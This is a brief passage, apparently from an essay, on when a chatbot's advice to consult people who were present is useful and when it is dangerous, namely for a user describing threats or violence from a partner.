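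The most useful advice is often to talk to somebody who was there. The user's sister knows why she left, and another guest may have heard the remark that the user forgot. Neither conversation gives a company access to anyone's messages. But this advice would be dangerous for a user who is afraid of the other person. If a user describes threats or violence by her partner, a chatbot should not send her back to him for his side of the story, or wait for proof before helping her find somewhere safe.
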